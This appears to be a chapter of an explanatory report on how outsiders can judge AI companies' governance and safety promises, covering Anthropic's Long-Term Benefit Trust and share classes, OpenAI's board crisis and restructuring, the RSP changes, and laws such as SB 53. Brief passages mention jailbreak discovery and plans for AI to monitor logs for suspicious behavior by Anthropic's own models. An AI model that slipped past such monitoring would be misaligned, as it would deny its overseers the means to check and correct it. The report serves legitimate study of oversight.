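Outsiders learn much more about a board or trust's power when it publicly overrules management than when it doesn't. Suppose an effective body has a 30% chance of doing so at least once in three years, and a powerless one has a 2% chance. Seeing this happen in that period multiplies the odds that the body is effective by 15. Not seeing it lowers those odds by only about 30%, because even an effective body usually has no reason to intervene.

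### How the Trust is supposed to work

Public benefit status allows Anthropic's directors to weigh the public interest against profit, but in an ordinary public benefit corporation the shareholders still choose the directors, and most shareholders want profit. The Trust is meant to fix this. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance the two when Anthropic's decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. Anthropic planned for five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

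In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) presented the Trust's design as a way to fine-tune ordinary corporate governance. The Trust holds shares but doesn't profit from them, so it can choose directors without thinking about the share price. All three disclosed that they were Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they were defending their client's design.

The Trust owns a single share of Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise management against it and urge the directors they had elected to stop it. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new majority could order the chief executive to hold the model back or dismiss him. The trustees can't give that order themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals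 who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the company's S-1 filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

The trustees need early warning because these steps take time and a company can release a model in an afternoon. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), posting on the forum LessWrong, found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company's charter requires it to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. It is unclear whether an ordinary release to customers would count as a transfer, or whether the board has to approve releases. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on releases.

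### The board before the offering

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its board had seven seats. According to loops's account of October 7, 2026, common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, holders of voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the Trust had the right to fill the other four seats. It had filled three with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

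The empty seat left the board with six directors, so the Trust's three could tie a vote but not win it on their own. The charter let the chief executive break ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan had all voted to delay a model and the other three had disagreed, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter. He presumably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would have failed anyway.

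The Trust was slow to fill its board seats from the start. Anthropic described it publicly in September 2023, but the Trust's first director, Kreps, joined only in May 2024, and Hastings followed a year later. The trustees' appointees first became a majority in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, and lost it about a month later when Kreps left. For most of its history, the Trust has not had the majority that Anthropic's supporters cite. The delay may reflect a careful search for good directors, and the company had planned to phase in the Trust's powers over several years. Outsiders can check whether the Trust controls the board by counting its appointees among the directors now serving.

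### Five classes of shares

The public offering changed who holds the rest of the power. Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for the founders. The S-1 describes five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
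|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

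Class F is also a single share. It carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, including the election of every director the Trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock cannot dilute Class F, and that a co-founder could give away 98% of her ordinary shares and keep her say in how Class F votes.

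The founders have to act as a group. If most can't agree, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and the Trust will run it once enough of them have gone.

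The Trust and the founders can together elect every director. Other investors had one seat before the offering, but now they cannot fill any seat against the founders' wishes. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who would trade safety for profit, but an outsider still has to trust the founders.

The founders' voting control is also weak evidence of their motives, since founders who cared only about money or power would want it just as much. Giving the Trust a board majority is better evidence, because founders who planned to put profit first would be reluctant to let strangers dismiss them. The more easily the founders can take that power back, the weaker this evidence is.

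### Ways around the Trust

According to the S-1, employees can vote on limited matters through Class E. The board's nominating committee can reportedly send some of the Trust's decisions to such a vote, which would fit Mowshowitz's reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee to be independent but exempts any "controlled company". KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and this exemption allows an executive to serve on the committee.

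An employee vote could protect the company from a reckless or incompetent Trust. Anthropic's staff know its models better than the trustees do, and many took their jobs because they worry about AI. But they also own ordinary shares, whose price could fall if the Trust delayed an important model. A vote would be a better safeguard if the company published the result and the trustees' reasons for the disputed decision.

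Shareholders may have another way around the Trust. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust. He also argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The charter contains no such override, according to loops, who infers that it must be in the Trust's own agreement. Using it reportedly requires the support of 85% of the shareholders.

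The effect of an 85% threshold for overriding the Trust depends on whether Anthropic counts general votes or shares owned. If it counts general votes, nobody can reach 85% without the founders, who control 50.1%. The founders would need another 34.9 points, about 70% of everyone else's votes. If it counts shares owned, the founders hold only about 9%, based on the value of their stakes at the offering price, and the other shareholders could override the Trust without them. In 2024 the obvious worry was that large investors would combine against the Trust. If Anthropic counts general votes, the founders could now prevent that, but they could also lead an override themselves.

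The designers had a reason to include some override. Trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and a trust that no one could change might leave a $1.5 trillion company under the control of people who had become corrupt or foolish. Anthropic has called the Trust an experiment. A high threshold for using the override is a reasonable compromise, and Stein-Perlman's title overstates his evidence. But he was right that outsiders need to read the terms to tell whether the override protects against bad trustees or lets the company evade the Trust's control.

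### What is public, and what is in force

The structure in the S-1 was only a proposal when Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026. By November 3 the company had filed an amended version, which Rijo says added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and two days later Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed. The filing said the founders would receive their Class F share just before the closing, so the new structure should now be in force. Stokel-Walker's account from the first day of trading gives the same main terms as the October filing, with 50.1% of general votes for the founders and four of seven directors for the Trust.

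Publishing the trust agreement would settle most of the arguments about the override. It was still secret in October, when loops called on Anthropic to publish it and a separate voting agreement that might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. On October 22, a *Wall Street Journal* report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called the Trust opaque and said its rules were undisclosed. Companies attach important contracts to a registration statement as exhibits, so the exhibit list of the final S-1 is the first place to look for both agreements. A summary in the main text would be a poor substitute for the full agreements, because who can overrule whom depends on the exact definitions.

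### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their successors for one-year terms. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission but also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

Four trustees were serving in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the fifth seat was vacant.

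The trustees are distinguished people with reputations to lose, and none seems to need Anthropic's approval to have a career. But none is known mainly for AI safety research, unlike Paul Christiano, who left the Trust in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Experienced outsiders may be better at noticing that an executive is evading a question but worse at knowing which technical question to ask, though they could hire independent experts to help with that.

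The vacancy arose when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic (2026) had announced his appointment as a trustee that January, so within seven months he went from overseeing the company's management to joining it. His move is the clearest test so far of the trustees' independence. No evidence suggests that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, but job talks are a conflict of interest for a trustee just as they are for an evaluator. The Trust could largely prevent such conflicts by barring trustees from working for the company for, say, two years after they leave. It could also publish when Cuéllar's job talks began and whether he stepped back from the Trust's business during them.

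### What the trustees have influenced

According to Kahn, the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and its effects on society. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trust can also block important decisions. Both descriptions are compatible with the S-1's statement that the trustees don't manage the company, because trustees who can replace most of the board can expect executives to listen to them.

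There is no public example of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust overruling management, and any private influence it has is hard for outsiders to verify. The trustees may have shaped the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, but an outsider would need dated minutes, or a trustee's account of what management first wanted, to tell their advice from management's own plan.

The Trust's appointments are easier to see. Reuters reported in October that the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the Trust. Narasimhan has run a company that must prove its products safe before selling them. That experience is useful, though a drug company has to convince a regulator and Anthropic mostly doesn't. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect would vote on a costly delay, so an outsider would also want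 to know whether the company pays those directors in shares.

The Trust also comments publicly in the last two pages of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its own progress. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith" and promises a report every year. If the trustees use those pages to name a decision they opposed, that would be some evidence of their independence. Praise would be much weaker evidence, since timid trustees and satisfied ones would both offer it.

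### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board is the most famous example of a board that used its power. In 2023 the company was controlled by a nonprofit board with a legal duty to its mission rather than to investors. On November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but it couldn't make the decision last. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been preparing to let employees sell shares at a high price. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Four days after the dismissal he was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

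Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. The episode, which people often describe as a fight between safety and profit, is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board found a dangerous model and explained the danger publicly. The directors gave employees only a vague reason, and people rarely accept a drastic decision without a good one. A board with a documented safety finding might have kept the support of more employees.

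The episode is much stronger evidence about who holds power in an AI company. Even without a seat on the board, researchers can resign, investors can withhold money, and a partner that supplies the computing can offer everyone jobs. Anthropic's trustees would face the same pressures if they tried to remove Dario Amodei, and the founders who control the general shareholder vote have worked with him for years. The accusation about candor also points to a problem for boards, since directors who depend on the chief executive for information may realize that it was incomplete only after they have relied on it.

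### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. This gives it more formal power than the Trust has at Anthropic, where the founders control the election of the remaining directors. But because of its large financial stake, the foundation has more to spend on charity when OpenAI's value rises, and a long delay to a profitable model could shrink its budget.

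The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, set conditions before agreeing not to object to its restructuring. Both oversee charitable assets. California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed. The memorandum confirms the foundation's power over the board and gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures. The committee can also halt a release, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

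That last condition is unusually strong, because the law normally gives directors of a public benefit corporation wide leeway. A director of OpenAI who voted to release a risky model because the company needed the revenue would break the condition.

However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker. Directors who have approved a product plan for the company may find it awkward to block the product when they act for the foundation. Aprill also said that the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants.

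OpenAI has partly separated safety oversight from commercial decisions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, can observe but not vote at the commercial board's meetings. Both can therefore judge a release without having first approved the business plan behind it.

Under OpenAI's published safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The board's safety committee has to intervene to change that decision, so if its members are busy, poorly informed or reluctant to challenge management, the release goes ahead. A rule requiring the committee's signature before each major release would stop releases from going ahead by default and create a record of who approved them.

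### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, sued in 2024 to enforce its original mission. He argued that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for private gain. He had founded a competing AI company, xAI, the year before, so he had a commercial reason to obstruct OpenAI as well as a principled one. That made him an awkward representative of the public, though it didn't make his legal argument wrong.

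In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the lawsuit continued, and OpenAI completed it that October. In the meantime, the attorneys general won concrete terms. They could claim to act for the public because enforcing charitable purposes is part of their job, whereas a donor must first persuade a court that his gifts gave him a right to sue. Few donors could afford years of litigation against a company as rich as OpenAI, so outsiders who rely on the foundation depend mainly on two elected officials and their successors to oversee it.

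### What public benefit status lets anyone enforce

Delaware law requires the directors of both companies' commercial arms to consider the people the company materially affects, but this requirement is weaker than it may sound because those people can't sue if the directors weigh their interests badly. A family harmed by an AI system might be able to sue over its injury, but it couldn't ask a court to rule that the directors had neglected humanity's interests.

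Only shareholders with at least 2% of the company's shares can bring that kind of case. If the stock is listed on an exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, before it was listed, 2% was worth about $19 billion. At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. The offering therefore greatly widened the group that could sue, since a medium-sized foundation worried about AI, or several small investors acting together, could now buy enough shares.

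A shareholder who sued would still find it hard to win. The law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict, and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Suppose Anthropic's board read a worrying test report, heard from the people who wrote it, discussed it for two days and then approved the release. A court would be unlikely to overrule the board, even if most safety researchers thought the decision was wrong. The shareholder would have a better case if the directors had never asked for the report. The law does more to make directors follow a careful procedure than to make them put safety first.

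Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to give shareholders a statement at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit. It doesn't require them to publish the statement or have it audited by an outside party, so Anthropic's annual public report goes beyond the legal minimum.

Since 2020, Delaware has by default let a public benefit corporation abandon its purpose with the board's approval and a simple majority of the shareholders' votes. Anthropic's founders could supply that majority with their Class F shares alone, but a board with a full set of Trust-elected directors could refuse to propose the change. Reuters reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. Enforcing those provisions would then depend on shareholders willing to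 sue.

Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Anthropic could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. This gives the right to sue to the company and its investors, whom the Trust may need to resist, whereas at OpenAI a public official who owns no shares can act.

| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members? | Existing trustees; the founders helped choose the first ones | Existing directors |
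| Who can remove them? | One-year terms; the other rules were unpublished in October 2026 | Fellow directors |
| Who can amend its powers? | Reportedly 85% of shareholders; founders and employees can together overrule it | The foundation, within the attorneys general's conditions |
| Who can enforce them in court? | The company and large, long-standing shareholders | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
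| What does it get to know? | Advance notice of certain major actions | What its safety committee reviews and what its directors learn on the commercial board |
| Has it overruled management? | No public example | It dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days |

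## Public commitments and what happens when they change

A lab can tell the public in advance what it will do when its technology becomes dangerous, and outsiders can compare its promises with what it later does. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, but removed that promise in February 2026. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, but within a year it disbanded the team that was supposed to receive it.

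### What makes a promise credible

A credible promise has a result that outsiders can observe and a trigger clear enough that nobody can argue about whether it applies. The company also loses something if it breaks or withdraws the promise.

Suppose a lab could earn $200 million by breaking a promise, the penalty is $1 billion, and outsiders have a 10% chance of catching it. The expected penalty is only $100 million, so a lab that cares about nothing but money breaks the promise. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 50%, the expected penalty is $500 million and the lab keeps its word. But if it can withdraw the promise at a cost of $50 million in bad publicity, it will do that instead, and the $1 billion penalty no longer matters. For such a lab, a promise holds only if

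gain from breaking it < probability of detection × penalty, and gain from breaking it < cost of withdrawing it.

Many real pledges are too vague for anyone to detect a breach. In 2023, AI companies told the White House that they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Almost any company with such a team could say it had done this. A checkable version might read:

> From March 1, 2027, we will not put a new model on general sale until our head of trust and safety has signed a release form. We will publish every form, signed or refused, within 30 days. If we sell a model without a signed form, we will pay $100 million to a named charity, under a contract that the charity can enforce. We can weaken this pledge only after 12 months' public notice.

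A sale triggers the pledge, and everyone can see a sale, so a missing form would reveal a breach. The notice period stops the company from dropping the pledge the week before an awkward release. Being able to check the promise doesn't necessarily make it valuable, though, because the company could still appoint a head of trust and safety who signs everything.

### The White House commitments

The pledge about trust and safety teams was part of a set of eight voluntary commitments. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how well all 16 companies had kept them.

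The research team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. The commitment on outside reporting of flaws, for example, became two indicators: whether a company offers bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its existing bounty program covers its AI systems. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

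| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53%. Adobe's listed score is probably a misprint, because the study's averages come out right only if Adobe scored 50%.

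Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but many earned those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

The average score for outside reporting was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. This surprised the researchers, because a bounty works only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has a strong reason to advertise it. Low scores on this commitment are therefore better evidence of inaction than low scores on weight security, which a company may have good reasons to keep private.

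The study scores only what companies made public, which is its main limitation. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its word. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its word, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Readers also can't tell from the scores what companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but they may have done so anyway because it is good marketing.

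The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them. They also suggest that companies report six months later on what they have done, including whether they changed anything because of the commitment. Without such a report, a careless company can outscore a diligent one by publishing more.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was much more specific. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. If a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic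 as saying that the system "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready.

Anthropic's promise specified a trigger and what would follow, but the company itself judged whether a model had reached that trigger. The only penalty for breaking the promise was embarrassment, and the company could rewrite the policy.

Anthropic's early conduct under the policy was mixed. In October 2024, the company disclosed several small shortfalls, including a round of tests finished three days late. Hardly anyone outside the company would have noticed, so the admission is mild evidence of good faith. But the company then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, it revised the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer had to be protected against theft by sophisticated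 insiders. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic removed its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It describes its own safety goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and says it will grade itself on them.

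Anthropic gave two reasons for changing its commitments. The first was that rivals might not stop, and if a careful lab paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic makes the same argument for being at the frontier. The second was that it had found specifying exact safeguards for future models too rigid, and it now prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks committing to specifics was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

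Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some now treat every lab's safety commitments as worthless. They argue that a commitment matters only when a company would rather not keep it, so one that the company can remove as that moment approaches was never a commitment.

The timing supports the critics. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic withdrew the promise before it ever had to pause, and it also said that the situation it feared, in which a careful lab paused while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen.

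One defense is that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, makes this argument but concedes that it was easy to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had encouraged this view by describing the policy as binding in this way on more than a dozen occasions, and by contrasting it with vaguer assurances about not pushing the frontier.

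The written policy supports the defenders, while the employees' assurances, if the commenter reports them accurately, support the critics. A person who took a job at Anthropic because of those assurances cannot get the years back. But the claim that the policy was never a commitment is too strong. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the biological weapons threshold. The policy appears to have worked when keeping it was moderately burdensome, but Anthropic dropped the part that could have been ruinous.

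Removing the promise is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. A lab that sincerely believed pausing alone would help careless rivals would have removed it, and so would a lab that wanted the revenue. The removal is much stronger evidence about how far to rely on the company's next promise, since anyone can now see how easily Anthropic can withdraw one. The chief executive and one other officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

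### What is left of the promise

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their safety.

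Neither situation is likely to arise. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A single careless competitor would also release Anthropic from its duty to match the others.

Some of the new obligations are easier to check than the old ones. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of these reports and has had to approve the reviewers. The company also sets itself goals with deadlines. In February, for example, it promised to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, ways around a model's safeguards. The method had to match everyone in the company's public bounty program combined by January 1, 2027. According to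 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on October 6.

That goal had a deadline and a measure of success, although Anthropic made the comparison itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish a policy on the speed of AI development by that date. Outsiders will be able to see whether the policy appears on time and whether it contains a limit that could force Anthropic to slow down.

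### The research threshold in November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet it. The first requires a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says it has met the second, which requires the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

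Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing together normally make training 9 times as effective each year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in one year. This is a much higher bar than doubling each researcher's productivity.

The evidence put Anthropic close to the threshold. Anthropic said in August that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR calculated that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97 (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking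 that Anthropic had not crossed it.

Anthropic based its November decision on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. There is good reason to allow this, since measured progress lags behind the research that produces it, and a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders can't check the forecast because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic has not said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

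The determination commits Anthropic to more safety work but not to a pause. The company plans to log all critical steps in AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behavior by its own models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. Under the policy in force until February, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so the same determination could have forced it to stop.

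Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. But the determination is about future models, so Anthropic could argue that no current model requires a review. The day before the announcement, it said it did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold.

Other measures followed on November 30, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented them as voluntary steps toward the legislation he wants. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei did not need the old promise to take these steps, and OpenAI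 did not need one to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. This new commitment has the same weaknesses as earlier ones. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, only insiders can see when it starts using one, and there is no penalty for breaking the rule. Because the company calls it an experiment, ending it would have few consequences. Embedded evaluators could at least confirm the dates.

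### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made its best-known safety promise in July 2023, when it announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike were to lead the team.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power even though the team never came close to using 20%. According to the same report, the company had never set out how to calculate the 20%.

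OpenAI's pledge included a number but could still be read in very different ways. If the company had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, the team would get 20 units, perhaps 5 a year for four years. If OpenAI was using 1,000 units a year by the end, the team's share that year would be 0.5%. A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing each year would have expected 200 units that year. OpenAI also didn't say when the team would get its share, so it could answer any complaint in the first three years by saying that the rest was coming.

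OpenAI could have fixed this by stating the total, setting a minimum for each quarter, and publishing what the team used. Such reporting is possible, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. If a lab published that breakdown every quarter, outsiders could track whether it was keeping a promise about safety research.

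The episode also shows that a promise needs someone who can enforce it. The team's own members had the strongest interest in the 20%, and their main remedy was to resign. Their resignations embarrassed OpenAI but didn't move any computing power to safety research.

### How law can add a penalty

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some safety promises legal force. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

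SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a company is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law protects employees who report certain dangers from retaliation. Only California's attorney general can seek a fine, of up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes, so publicity and legal demands for documents are probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

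SB 53 largely lets companies word their own promises. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own over long periods.

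A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document the law covers. Anthropic says in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Missing a goal in the policy would therefore not automatically break the law, though lying about it might.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. The investigation alone should not lower anyone's trust very much, because a subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not establish that anyone lied, and because the administration was already in a dispute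 with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order that forbids further deception and seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. If a lab advertised a safeguard that it had quietly switched off, the FTC could use the same process to turn the marketing claim into a binding obligation.

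A false safety claim can cost a company far more under securities law. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement or misleading omission in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so if a false safety claim had inflated the price by 10%, buyers could seek about $8 billion. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they investigated carefully.

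This may explain why Anthropic used an amendment to its share prospectus to announce that it had met the research threshold. The amendment appeared eight days before regulators cleared the offering. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The wording had changed quickly across earlier drafts. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it admitted that this had already happened. Like the filing's risk factors, these corrections protect the company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of its motives.

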